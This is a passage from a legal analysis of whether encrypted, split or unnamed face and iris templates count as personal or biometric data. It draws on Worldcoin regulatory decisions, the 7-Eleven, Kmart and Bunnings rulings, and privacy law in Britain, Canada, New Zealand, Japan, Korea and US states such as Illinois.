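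The main answer seems stronger than the second. BayLDA decided the case nine months before *SRB*, and its statement that pseudonymised data is personal data now has to be read with the Court's distinction between those who can undo the protection and those who can't. Shares held by independent organisations would be a harder case, and BayLDA accepted that the result might differ if an independent third party processed some of them on its own authority. But *SRB* doesn't change the position of a controller that uses the shares to recognise people.

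BayLDA also claimed that the foundation could derive iris codes from good-quality pictures on social media, but cited no experiment to support this. Few would dispute the equivalent claim about faces, because face-recognition software works with ordinary photographs. In that respect, the argument for treating split templates as personal data is stronger for faces than for irises.

On Article 9, the foundation said it only sorted people into two categories, "new human user" and "existing human user". BayLDA replied that categorisation reads a characteristic such as eye colour directly, whereas this system compared each person with stored templates. It gave the example of cameras that follow someone who commits an assault in a busy square, so that the police can stop them as they leave. BayLDA considers this unique identification, even though nobody learns the person's name. It also quoted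 the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on police use of face recognition, which include following a person through a crowd without necessarily establishing who they are.

The decision therefore supports the EDPB's view that recognising an unnamed person can fall under Article 9. It is not a court ruling, but it reflects more than one regulator's opinion, because BayLDA coordinated it with the other European authorities concerned (BayLDA, *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation*, 2024).

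The foundation did ask users for consent, but only to create the code and compare it with those already stored. For keeping the code and comparing later applicants with it, the foundation relied on its legitimate interest in preventing multiple registrations. BayLDA held that this second step needed explicit consent too. It reprimanded the foundation for storing readable codes and ordered it to:

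- erase the codes and shares collected from 24 July 2023 to 13 December 2024;
- obtain explicit consent for storing shares and comparing new users with them;
- let people have their codes and shares erased;
- stop that storage and comparison until it had met the previous two requirements.

The orders cover processing connected with the foundation's European subsidiary. Each carries a penalty payment of €50,000 for non-compliance and a further €5,000 for failing to report on it. BayLDA did not decide whether to impose a fine or whether the new design was secure enough, leaving both questions to separate proceedings.

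The company appealed, and Biometric Update reported in July 2025 that the company had paused its German operations to update the Orbs. The deadlines for the orders run from when the decision becomes final, so the appeal postpones them. Tools for Humanity's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said the decision concerned processes the company had abandoned. By then, according to Biometric Update, the system split each code into three pieces.

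### "Anonymised" computation and the Spanish warning

Spain had acted earlier, in March 2024, when its authority ordered the project to stop collecting data. By then the project had scanned some 400,000 people there, according to Biometric Update. The National Court upheld the order, and in June 2024 the company made a binding commitment to suspend its activity, according to the Spanish law firm Letslaw.

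On 23 January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the authority that it planned to reopen in Barcelona in February. It said that it had introduced "Anonymized Multi-Party Computation" (AMPC), which anonymised data once it left the Orb and avoided transferring or storing special-category data. Tools for Humanity had also become the sole controller for Orb data from users in Spain. The company said that the Worldcoin Foundation no longer processed any data because of the new design.

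Anonymising the data as it leaves the Orb would address a weakness of the 2024 version, which sent the newcomer's readable code to both companies. It would not by itself change BayLDA's main conclusion, because if Tools for Humanity still learns from the system whether a person has registered before, it can distinguish that person from everyone else.

The AEPD responded with a formal warning, based on the company's documents and its website as of 6 February 2026. The company had again argued that it did not aim to identify anyone. In going through the definition of biometric data, the AEPD noted that the Orb applies technical processing to iris images and that the resulting code is used to check that the person is unique and has not registered before. It also quoted the company's statement that the Orb can distinguish you from everyone else without storing personal data, even your name. The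 AEPD concluded that the company might be processing biometric data.

Another part of the new design, "personal custody", encrypts the images and other data with the user's key and stores them only on the user's phone. The AEPD doubted that this gave users full control, because they can reach the data only through the company's app. If any operator says the key stays with the individual but writes the app itself, a regulator should check whether an update could copy the key or use it without asking the user.

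The AEPD also found that the company's impact assessment, the risk analysis the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, did not establish whether the system was necessary and proportionate. It wanted a separate assessment for each biometric function, covering non-biometric alternatives and the extra risk of central storage. It could not find the legal basis or Article 9 exception for the biometric processing in the company's privacy documents.

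This warning is weaker evidence than the Bavarian decision. The GDPR allows a regulator to warn a company when planned processing may infringe the law, and the AEPD stressed that it did not need to be certain of an infringement. It did not find one, and it did not ban the relaunch. In Austria, the campaign group epicenter.works had asked the national authority in October 2025 to order an immediate, temporary stop to the project's collection of iris, eye and face data.

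### Airports and keys held by passengers

The EDPB had already considered who should hold the key in its Opinion 11/2024, adopted in May 2024 at the request of the French authority. It concerned airports and airlines that want to use face recognition to move passengers through checkpoints faster. The EDPB compared four ways of storing templates:

| Where the template is | Type of comparison | Could it comply? |
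|---|---|---|
| Only on the passenger's own device | Verification | Yes, with safeguards |
| In the airport's database, encrypted with a key that only the passenger holds | Verification | Yes, with safeguards |
| In the airport's database, encrypted under the airport operator's control | Identification | No |
| In the cloud, under the control of the airline or its provider | Identification | No |

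The EDPB found that only the first two gave passengers enough control to offset how intrusive the processing is. The other two were incompatible with data protection by design and, with only the measures described, would also breach the duty of security. Whether a central database was acceptable therefore depended on who could use the key. In all four cases, the EDPB treated the templates as biometric data and required passengers to enrol actively and consent. It also said that if the law doesn't require an identity check at a particular point, an airline should not introduce a biometric one.

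The Italian authority took up the same issue in September 2025, when it provisionally restricted FaceBoarding, the face-recognition boarding system at Milan's Linate airport. The airport operator stored passengers' templates centrally without giving passengers exclusive control over them, which put the system closer to the arrangements the EDPB had rejected. Anyone citing the order should check for a final decision.

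The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal makes a similar distinction in its exception for verification, which depends on the individual having sole control over the biometric data or the means of verification. The accompanying recital gives as examples a template stored only by the individual, and one that the controller stores in encrypted form while only the individual holds the key. The controller should know the biometric data only briefly during the check, or not at all.

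This would cover the traveller whose phone unlocks a template at the gate. It would not cover an operator that encrypts templates with its own key, or World ID's uniqueness check, because that check compares each newcomer with everyone already registered. It is less clear whether it would cover a system in which the individual's phone holds one of two shares. The operator could not compare anything without the phone, so the individual arguably has sole control over the means of verification, but the text does not mention shares.

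Companies that only verify their own users might argue that they don't need the exception. BayLDA quotes a 2015 Council document that supports this argument, in which the presidency said that the words "to uniquely identify" would not cover "simple authentication". But BayLDA also quotes the EDPB's police guidelines, which treat both authentication and identification as processing of special-category data. Systems that give individuals sole control would not need the argument, because the exception would cover them.

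In early December 2026 the exception was still only a proposal, so an operator that uses individual keys needs one of the existing exceptions.

### How long the encryption has to last

The case that encrypted templates are anonymous is stronger for an outsider who steals them without the key than for the operator. In paragraph 91 of its draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that properly implemented encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access to readable data. But encryption is meant to be reversible, so anyone assessing the data must consider whether people who have access to it but don't currently have the key could still decrypt it, for instance by finding a weakness in the encryption (cryptanalysis). If an assessment of anonymity relied on something staying secret and a security incident exposes it, the affected organisation must reassess the data.

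People can't replace their faces or irises after a breach as they would a password. BayLDA assumed that someone who registered with World ID at 18 might need protection for about 80 years, so it considered risks up to 2100. A thief can copy encrypted templates today and wait for a better attack, although ageing makes an old face template less useful than an old iris code.

The risk also depends on the particular scheme. Widely used homomorphic schemes are secure only if certain problems on structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions, with additional algebraic structure) are hard to solve. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data, also rely on such problems but use different parameters, so an assessment of those standards does not show whether a homomorphic scheme is safe. An operator using homomorphic encryption should ask its vendor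 for an assessment of the exact scheme and parameters in use.

### Whether strict classification discourages encryption

Operators can object that the regulators' approach gives them too little credit for protecting templates. Splitting templates among several parties costs more and makes comparisons slower and more complicated. But a company that does this and one that keeps readable templates both hold biometric data. Both need an exception under Article 9(2) if they use the data to recognise people. If better protection never changes the legal category, some companies will choose the cheaper system.

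Encrypting or splitting templates can still affect a company's legal position when the data remains biometric. BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing codes in readable form, and it named homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation among the methods that could provide adequate security if well implemented. It accepted that splitting the codes might improve security even though they remained biometric data. In the airport opinion, whether a central database could be lawful at all depended on the key arrangement. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a company need not notify the people affected by a breach if encryption has made their data unintelligible to whoever obtained it. Regulators also consider technical protection when they set fines.

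These advantages mostly help companies that already have valid consent or another exception. They help much less if an operator wants to recognise everyone who walks past a camera, because it still wouldn't have those people's consent. The objection has some force for that operator, but treating its templates as anonymous would remove the GDPR's protection from people it can still recognise. The proposed exception is a better incentive because it rewards companies for giving up the ability to search their databases. It would not help the camera operator, since passers-by have no key to present.

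## The answer under British, Canadian, Australian, New Zealand, Japanese and Korean law

Under EU law, a face-recognition operator can argue that an embedding is anonymous for a recipient, or that recognising someone without knowing their name is not "unique identification". How far it can make these arguments elsewhere depends on each country's definitions. Some laws explicitly list templates, others depend on how the operator uses the data, and Canada's federal statute does not define biometric data.

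A shop that stores encrypted embeddings without names, and compares them only to detect repeat customers, is a good test case. Australia's privacy regulator decided a nearly identical case in 2021.

### Australia: the 7-Eleven surveys

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 covers information about an identified individual or one "who is reasonably identifiable". It sets stricter conditions for sensitive information, which an organisation can generally collect only with consent and only if the collection is reasonably necessary. Sensitive information includes biometric information that is to be used for automated verification or identification. It also includes "biometric templates", which the Act lists without any condition about purpose.

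Between 15 June 2020 and 24 August 2021, 7-Eleven invited customers in 700 stores to rate their visit on a tablet. Australia's information commissioner at the time, Falk (2021), in *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, set out how the system worked:

1. The tablet photographed the customer when they first used it and again when they finished the survey.
2. After about 20 seconds it sent the photographs to a server run by 7-Eleven's supplier, which kept them for seven days.
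3. The supplier's software converted each photograph into an encrypted "faceprint" and estimated the customer's age and gender.
4. A second program compared the faceprint with all the others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. If two were very likely to match, it flagged the survey responses.

The company wanted to exclude people who answered more than once, such as an employee posing as a satisfied customer. It also wanted a rough idea of who was responding. The reports it received contained no images or faceprints.

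Customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys by March 2021, or roughly eight per store per day. If each store had one tablet, a typical comparison involved only a few other customers. This is probably among the mildest uses of face matching by a large retailer, which makes the outcome more informative.

7-Eleven argued that the images and faceprints were not personal information, because it didn't use them to identify, monitor or track anyone. Falk replied that a person is generally identified when they are distinguished from all other members of a group. The software compared faceprints to find which belonged to the same person, so even without a name, it distinguished that person from everyone else whose faceprint was on the server.

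The company also said that the supplier's system was separate from its own and that nobody matched the faceprints with customer data. But the system used each faceprint as an identifier for the person who had given a particular set of answers. Falk considered this link to the survey responses another reason the customers were reasonably identifiable.

7-Eleven argued that a faceprint was a random string of characters. It said that uploading the same photograph twice produced two different strings, and that nobody could use them to detect duplicates outside the supplier's matching program. Falk did not address this argument separately. The closest she came to an answer was her finding that the program compared the faceprints and linked them to responses.

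That answer is enough in 7-Eleven's case, because a system that can still find repeat respondents can link their records, however random the strings look. The same is true of a vendor's "hashes". The argument would be stronger for a thief or an independent recipient who had the strings but no access to the program. 7-Eleven's supplier had the program and ran it for 7-Eleven.

Most of the supplier's employees who could open the photographs saw only heavily blurred versions, but a few engineers could see the originals, and Falk considered a facial image generally enough to identify someone. She also held that creating a faceprint from a photograph counted as collecting the faceprint. 7-Eleven had no access to the faceprints, but she held that it had collected them because the supplier generated them at its request and for its purposes, and the contract gave 7-Eleven control over its data.

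After finding that the faceprints were personal information, Falk classified them as sensitive because they were both biometric information used for automated identification and biometric templates. Customers had not validly consented. The notices at the store entrances showed what looked like a security camera, and none explained that the survey tablet analysed faces.

The collection was also not reasonably necessary, because the company could have asked customers whether they had already completed the survey that day. It had never received a count of how many responses the system flagged, so it had little evidence of the problem it was trying to solve.

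7-Eleven switched off the cameras after seeing the regulator's preliminary view. It said that a faceprint "effectively expires" after 24 hours, because any later attempt to match it produced an error. It gave inconsistent evidence on deletion, saying first that the server deleted faceprints after seven days and later that they had no defined retention period. Falk was not satisfied that the faceprints had been destroyed or put beyond use. She rejected de-identification as a remedy because the system existed to identify people automatically, and ordered the company to destroy the faceprints within 90 days.

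Her test for identifying someone is broad. A critic could object that noticing the same face twice on one tablet does not reveal who the person is, and that storing the photographs for seven days made this an easier case than one in which the operator deletes images at once. Two later Australian cases involve operators with stronger arguments about deletion.

### Australia: faces held only briefly

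Kmart used face recognition in 28 Australian stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to detect refund fraud. Its cameras captured everyone who came in and everyone who went to the returns counter. The software converted the best image of each person into "feature vectors", another term for embeddings. It compared the vectors of people at the counter with those of everyone who had entered that store, and with a shared database of suspected fraudsters.

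Kmart's supplier said that nobody could reconstruct a face from the vectors alone. Kmart added that data about unmatched people was inaccessible and that the system deleted it automatically after a set period. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, considered neither point relevant to whether Kmart had collected sensitive information. The vectors came from physical characteristics unique to each person, and the system used them for matching. She doubted that any face-recognition system could work without biometric information.

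Kmart's challenge to this determination was still before the Administrative Review Tribunal in July 2026, according to the facial-recognition guide that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published that month. Her reasoning may therefore not be final, although the tribunal has since taken a similar approach to classification in a case about Bunnings.

Bunnings, a hardware chain, ran face recognition in up to 62 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. The system compared everyone who entered with a database of people the company associated with crime or violence. It deleted the face vectors after 4.17 milliseconds on average, according to Pointon Partners' *To scan or not to scan*.

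On 4 February 2026, the tribunal rejected Bunnings' argument that it had not "collected" anything about people who did not match. Bunnings had argued that the system only analysed their faces for a moment to decide whether to collect the information. According to Sparke Helmore's *Bunnings use of facial recognition*, the tribunal held that creating the vectors was a form of collection, that the server stored them in its working memory, and that the Act sets no minimum time. The photographs were sensitive information from the moment of capture, before any software converted them, because Bunnings took them for biometric identification.

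Bunnings nevertheless won on the main issue. The Privacy Act lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believes the collection is necessary to take appropriate action. The tribunal found that Bunnings met these conditions. In assessing whether the intrusion was proportionate, it considered that the system deleted unmatched data almost immediately and that nobody could reconstruct a face from the template.

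In Australia, quick deletion and irreversibility were therefore relevant to whether the collection was justified, but not to how the information was classified. That seems right, since neither stops the system from recognising people.

The OAIC noted that the tribunal still upheld findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have carried out a formal risk assessment. The privacy commissioner did not appeal, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027* reports that Bunnings will begin the rollout in South Australia.

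Few operators will be able to use Bunnings' defence. Bunnings had records of serious violence and repeat offending, and its large stores had several entrances and sold axes and screwdrivers. The OAIC warns that scanning everyone would not be proportionate for less serious conduct that involves neither violence nor repeat offending. A shop that only wants to count returning customers cannot cite unlawful activity as a justification and would normally need their consent.

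In 2023 the government promised new protections for facial recognition, but it had not introduced them when LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* discussed the ruling. Under the existing Act, an unnamed, encrypted embedding is very likely sensitive information for the shop that uses it.

### Britain: capability and purpose

Britain kept the GDPR's definitions when it left the EU, so the UK GDPR also distinguishes between personal data, biometric data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. British courts can take the EU court's recent judgments, including *SRB*, into account but are not bound by them. The most detailed British answers on face embeddings are in the regulator's guidance.

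The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* dates from March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. The ICO guidance uses two main indicators of identifiability, singling out and linkability. Like the EDPB, the ICO does not treat a unique row in a table as enough by itself to make someone identifiable.

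One of the ICO's examples is a table of early COVID-19 patients in south London, listed by age group and hospital area, with only one patient in their twenties. Because such young patients were rare at the time, someone might be able to connect that row with a news report. The ICO wants organisations to consider whether other information would let someone discover a person's real-world identity, or "take some action on a person specifically" without discovering it. An embedding makes such action possible whenever the person it represents walks past a connected camera.

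The ICO also shares the EDPB's view that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but has the same status for a processor as for its controller. The ICO applies the same rule to joint controllers. According to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the ICO lists hashing and encryption as pseudonymisation techniques, and pseudonymised personal data remains subject to data-protection law.

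The ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024) warns that biometric data "may be impossible to anonymise completely", because by definition it must be capable of identifying someone. The ICO requires organisations to encrypt biometric data appropriately, so encryption meets an obligation but does not take the data outside the law's scope. Deleting the data within a fraction of a second does not do so either.

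Whether data is biometric depends on its properties rather than the operator's intentions. But the ICO reads "unique identification" more narrowly than ordinary identifiability. It must be possible to single the person out accurately from the biometric information alone, an interpretation the ICO bases on *Bridges*, a case about police face recognition. An embedding that can be used to recognise a returning customer reliably would meet this test. An embedding from a blurred, distant face might not, but could still be personal data because of the time and place stored with it.

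Whether the data belongs to a special category then depends on the operator's purpose. The ICO applies the stricter rules from the moment of collection, even if the operator never finds a match. They also apply if the operator has no need to know who the person is, because it is "still singling someone out with accuracy". The EDPB takes the same view of unnamed recognition. The ICO gives checking whether someone has already signed up under a different identity as an example of biometric identification. 7-Eleven's survey system would very likely be covered by the British rules.

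The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO has marked both sets of guidance as under review because of it. The Act did not change the definitions of personal or biometric data. An earlier bill would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

The 2025 Act allows ministers to add new special categories but not to remove existing ones. It also relaxes the general rules on fully automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use special-category data. Whether face embeddings count as special-category data therefore matters more now to a shop that uses face recognition to refuse people entry automatically.

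### Canada: a general test, and Quebec's extra rules

Canada's federal private-sector law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers "information about an identifiable individual". It does not mention templates or define biometric information. The usual test for identifiability comes from *Gordon v Canada (Health)*, a 2008 Federal Court case about a journalist's request for the province field in a database of adverse drug reaction reports. Under that test, information is about an identifiable individual if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify an individual from it, alone or combined with other available information.

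That wording leaves more room for argument than Australia's list of sensitive information. An operator could argue that there is no serious possibility of anyone linking an encrypted list of numbers to a named person. The federal commissioner and two provincial counterparts did not accept a similar argument in their 2020 Cadillac Fairview investigation, and treated numerical representations of shoppers' faces as personal information.

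Guidance for businesses on biometrics, published by Canada's federal privacy commissioner in August 2025, treats biometric information as sensitive if it can uniquely identify someone. The classification therefore depends mainly on what the data can do. Purpose matters at the next stage, when the business must show that it has a legitimate need, that the system is effective, that no less intrusive means would achieve the same end, and that the loss of privacy is proportionate. It will also generally need express consent. The guidance is not binding, and under PIPEDA the commissioner must go to the Federal Court for an order against a company.

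Under federal law, an unnamed, encrypted embedding is probably sensitive personal information for a shop that can match it. A recipient without the key or the matching software could reasonably argue that it is not personal information under the "serious possibility" test.

Quebec has stricter rules of its own. Its private-sector privacy law covers information that relates to a person and allows someone to identify them directly or indirectly, and it gives biometric information as an example of sensitive information. It also separates two operations that vendors tend to confuse:

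- **De-identified information** no longer allows anyone to identify the person directly. It is still personal information.
- **Anonymised information** irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly, as far as is reasonably foreseeable.

Removing the name from an embedding at most de-identifies it. A 2024 Quebec regulation requires an organisation that anonymises data to consider isolation, linkage and inference, much as the EDPB's draft does. An operator whose system recognises returning customers would have difficulty with isolation and linkage.

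A second Quebec statute, the Act to establish a legal framework for information technology, applies specifically to biometric systems. An organisation that uses a biometric process to verify or confirm identity needs express consent and must first notify the provincial regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. An organisation that creates a database of "biometric characteristics or measurements" must notify the Commission at least 60 days before using it. The Act does not mention templates, but "measurements" is broad enough to include them.

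In February 2025 the regulator applied these rules to the supermarket company Metro, which wanted to compare shoppers with a database of people linked to shoplifting or fraud. It held that this amounted to verifying identity and that Metro needed shoppers' express consent before launching the system. Bunnings' defence would therefore have failed in Quebec.

It is not entirely clear whether the Metro decision covers a shop that recognises returning customers without knowing who they are. Metro's database concerned particular suspects, and recognising someone as "same visitor as Monday" is a less natural example of verifying an identity. The shop would have to notify the regulator about its database either way, because that duty does not depend on whether the system verifies identity.

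### New Zealand: named templates, but only in biometric systems

New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 applies to "information about an identifiable individual", much like the Canadian statute. The detailed rules are in the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025*, which the privacy commissioner issued under that Act. The code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems, but organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

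The code expressly includes biometric templates, along with the samples and features they come from. It applies when an organisation uses the information for biometric processing, meaning automated verification, identification or categorisation. The code does not cover ordinary security footage until the organisation intends to use it for such processing.

The code is wider than Article 9 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers categorisation. A screen that sorts viewers into demographic groups can fall under the code even if it could never recognise any of them again, provided they are identifiable at the time.

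An organisation does not always need consent. It must believe on reasonable grounds that the processing is necessary for a lawful purpose, which includes showing that the processing works and that no alternative with less risk would achieve the purpose. It must also adopt suitable safeguards and conclude that the processing is proportionate. Template protection and quick deletion can help meet these requirements, but the code still applies to the template.

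The commissioner had already taken this approach in an inquiry into a face-recognition trial at 25 North Island supermarkets run by Foodstuffs. The system scanned about 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts. It deleted more than 99.9% of the scans within a minute. In June 2025 the commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, partly because of safeguards like this rapid deletion, but he did not treat the deleted faces as outside the Act.

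Neither the trial nor the inquiry settles how the law treats unnamed customers, since the supermarkets were looking for known offenders. But the code's wording makes it difficult for a shop to argue that its encrypted embeddings don't count as biometric data, because they are templates used for automated recognition. The shop's remaining argument would be that the customers are not identifiable, which is hard to support when the system is designed to pick them out again.

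### Japan: the embedding as an identification code

Japan has the most direct route to treating an embedding as personal information. Under its Act on the Protection of Personal Information, information is generally personal if it can identify a specific living individual, either by itself or when readily combined with other information. Information that contains an "individual identification code" is also personal, even if the operator can't combine it with anything else.

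Such codes include bodily features converted into computer-usable data that can identify a specific individual. A cabinet order lists the qualifying features, including the appearance of a face as determined by its bone structure, skin colour, and the position and shape of the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts. The regulator's guidelines apply this to feature data extracted so that a device or software can authenticate the person.

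A face embedding fits this description if it is accurate enough for authentication, even though its numbers do not have to correspond to particular features. A set of numbers that reveals only someone's approximate age would not qualify as a code, though it could be personal information for another reason.

Encryption does not change this classification. Under the guidelines of Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, information about an individual can be personal information whether or not it is encrypted. The law has separate categories for pseudonymised and anonymised information, but an operator must remove every individual identification code to use either. A dataset that keeps embeddings for matching therefore cannot be "anonymously processed information" under Japanese law, even if it contains nothing else about the people.

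The classification has milder consequences than it suggests, because facial feature data is not on Japan's list of information that requires special care. That list includes race, religious belief, medical history and criminal record, and an operator generally needs consent for anything on it. A shop that collects embeddings must specify its purpose and either notify customers of it or publish it, but doesn't normally need their consent. An operator in Japan therefore has less reason than one in the EU to argue that its embeddings are anonymous, and the argument is less likely to succeed.

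That gap prompted the commission to propose stricter rules in its reform policy of January 2026. Companies handling facial feature data would have to publish certain details about its use, and people could more easily make them stop using it. Companies also could not share the data with third parties on an opt-out basis. These proposals would change operators' duties, which implies that the law already covers embeddings. Anyone applying Japanese law should check whether amendments based on the policy are in force, and from what date.

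### Korea: why the operator created the data

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers information that identifies a living individual, either alone or when easily combined with other information. Whether the combination is easy depends on the time, cost and technology required, and on whether the other information is realistically available. The Act defines pseudonymised information as personal information. It does not cover information that, considering the same factors, can no longer identify anyone.

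The stricter rules apply to sensitive information, which under Article 18 of the Act's enforcement decree includes information about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that is generated by technical means to recognise a particular individual. This describes a template fairly exactly, although the decree does not use that word.

The Korean regulator's 2021 biometrics guidelines distinguish original information, such as a photograph, from the feature information that software extracts from it. A photograph is not sensitive merely because it shows a face, but feature information is sensitive if the operator generated it to recognise someone. As under Article 9 of the GDPR, researchers who do no matching can therefore argue that their embeddings are not sensitive. A shop that computes embeddings to spot returning customers has a much weaker argument.

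In 2021 Korea's data-protection regulator fined Facebook about 6.4 billion won for creating face templates of some 200,000 Korean users without proper consent. Those users had named accounts, so the case is little help in judging how the law treats unnamed embeddings.

The second, more useful case is from September 2024, when Korea's regulator fined the Worldcoin Foundation and Tools for Humanity a total of about 1.1 billion won. It treated their iris codes as sensitive information because a code can distinguish one person from everyone else and the person cannot change it. The project used the codes to detect repeat registrations without needing names, which is similar to how 7-Eleven used faces.

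Korean security standards also require organisations to encrypt the biometric information they store for authentication. As in Britain, it would be odd if an operator could escape the law by taking a measure the law requires. An unnamed, encrypted embedding is therefore likely to be sensitive information in Korea if the operator created it to recognise people, and the operator would normally need separate consent to process it.

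### The six countries compared

These laws differ most when an operator can recognise people but says it does not intend to. In Japan, an embedding good enough for authentication is personal information whatever its purpose, and Australia lists biometric templates as sensitive without mentioning purpose. In Britain and Korea, by contrast, the operator's intentions decide whether the stricter rules apply. New Zealand also lists templates, but its code applies only if the organisation uses them in a biometric system.

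An independent recipient without the key has its best arguments in Britain and Canada, where the test depends on what someone could realistically do with the data, and its worst in Japan, because of the guidelines on encryption. The last column of the table gives the likely result in early December 2026 for a shop that holds the key, or has a supplier that does, and uses the embeddings to recognise returning customers.

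| Jurisdiction | Test for personal information | Does the law name templates? | Does purpose affect the classification? | Unnamed, encrypted embedding used by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used | No, but the definition of biometric data covers them | Yes, for special-category status | Special-category biometric data |
| Canada (federal) | Serious possibility of identifying someone | No | Little; it matters more to whether the use is appropriate | Sensitive personal information |
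| Quebec | Allows direct or indirect identification | No, but it names biometric "measurements" | Yes, for the consent rule on verifying identity | Sensitive personal information; the shop must notify the regulator of the database |
| Australia | Reasonably identifiable | Yes | Not for templates; yes for other biometric information | Sensitive information |
| New Zealand | Identifiable individual | Yes, in the 2025 code | Yes; the code covers biometric processing | Biometric information under the code |
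| Japan | Identifies a specific individual, or contains an identification code | No, but it names computer codes made from facial features | Little; accuracy matters more | Personal information, but not in the special-care category |
| Korea | Identifies someone alone or when easily combined with other information | No, but the decree describes them | Yes, for sensitive status | Sensitive information |

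## The answer under United States law

*Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) found no comprehensive federal statute on biometrics or data privacy, so the status of a face template in the United States depends mainly on state law. Some state laws list the kinds of data they cover, such as fingerprints. Others cover data that could identify someone, and still others cover only data that a business uses or intends to use to identify someone. If "identify" means learning who someone is, a template that only recognises unnamed repeat visitors may be covered by a law that lists kinds of data but not by one that depends on how the data is used.

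### Illinois, Texas and California

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, has produced most of the case law because people can sue under it without proving any injury beyond the violation. Before collecting someone's biometric data, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A company that violates the Act owes at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If the shopping centre from the earlier examples were in Illinois and had negligently collected templates of 50,000 visitors without a release, those visitors could claim $50 million.

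A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, however often the company scanned them. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied that limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

BIPA protects biometric identifiers and biometric information, which the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines separately. Biometric information is information based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual", "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", so converting a face scan into numbers or encrypting it doesn't take it outside the Act. The definition of a biometric identifier is a list with no identification requirement, and much of the litigation is about whether the word "identifier"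 implies one.

| State | Central wording | Type of definition | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "scan of hand or face geometry" | List, which some courts limit to scans that can identify someone | Yes |
| Texas | "record of hand or face geometry" | List | No, only the attorney general |
| California | "is used or is intended to be used" to establish identity | Use | Only for certain data breaches |

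The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* requires a business to give notice and get consent before it captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Ferrero reports that Texas obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024. Since 1 January 2026 the law has exempted processing biometric identifiers to develop or offer AI systems, unless someone uses the system for "uniquely identifying a specific individual". It also exempts AI systems that detect fraud or other illegal activity. A Texas shop looking for shoplifters can therefore claim an exemption that isn't available to a shop measuring customer loyalty.

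California's definition of biometric data used to cover bodily characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity (California Legislature, 2019), but the current wording, contained in the 2024 bill *SB 1223*, depends on whether they are used that way. This gives a company that computes embeddings only to study image quality a better argument that the definition doesn't cover them. The shopping centre could also argue that it never establishes anyone's identity, but it couldn't call its table aggregate information, because California excludes individual records from that category even after a business has de-identified them.

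### Facebook's "face signature"

The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) is the main appellate ruling for an operator that says the numbers it computes from faces can't identify anyone. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which proposed names for people in photographs, cropped and aligned each face and computed a string of numbers from it, which Facebook called a "face signature". It compared the signature with the stored face templates of the uploader's connections who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not there was a match.

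A face signature was therefore a short-lived embedding, which existed for "a tiny fraction of a second".

The trial judge had ruled for Meta because he thought it unreasonable to require consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning, since BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data. But it held that even a scan of face geometry falls outside the Act if it cannot identify a person. It relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier", on the fact that everything on the Illinois list is unique to a person, and on related definitions that mention identification.

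Meta's evidence came from Gary McCoy, a product manager, who declared that the numbers in a face signature did not correspond to facial features or the distances between them, that nobody could reverse-engineer them, and that non-users were anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer pointed out that a face signature could be used to predict age and gender, that Facebook had marked his face as "recognizable", and that the data included the position of his face in the photograph.

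The court found that none of this evidence showed an ability to identify Zellmer. Knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and the numbers had wrongly matched him to a woman. The "recognizable" marker meant only that the image contained a face the software could process further. Because Zellmer had no other evidence, Meta won without a trial.

McCoy's description would fit almost any modern embedding, including those that recognise people very accurately. Whether anyone can reverse the numbers also matters little if the software can match them. A better reason for the outcome is that Facebook created templates only for its users, so it had no template of Zellmer's face to compare with his face signature, and it deleted the signature immediately. None of his three facts showed that Facebook could link his face across photographs.

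The court limited its conclusion to "the record before us" and did not decide whether creating a face signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. *Zellmer* is therefore weak support for an operator that stores templates. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), which Facebook users brought over the same feature, the Ninth Circuit had described the creation of stored face templates as the "very substantive harm targeted by BIPA". That ruling was about whether the users had an injury they could sue over, but the *Zellmer* judges distinguished it without questioning it.

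### Whose ability to identify counts

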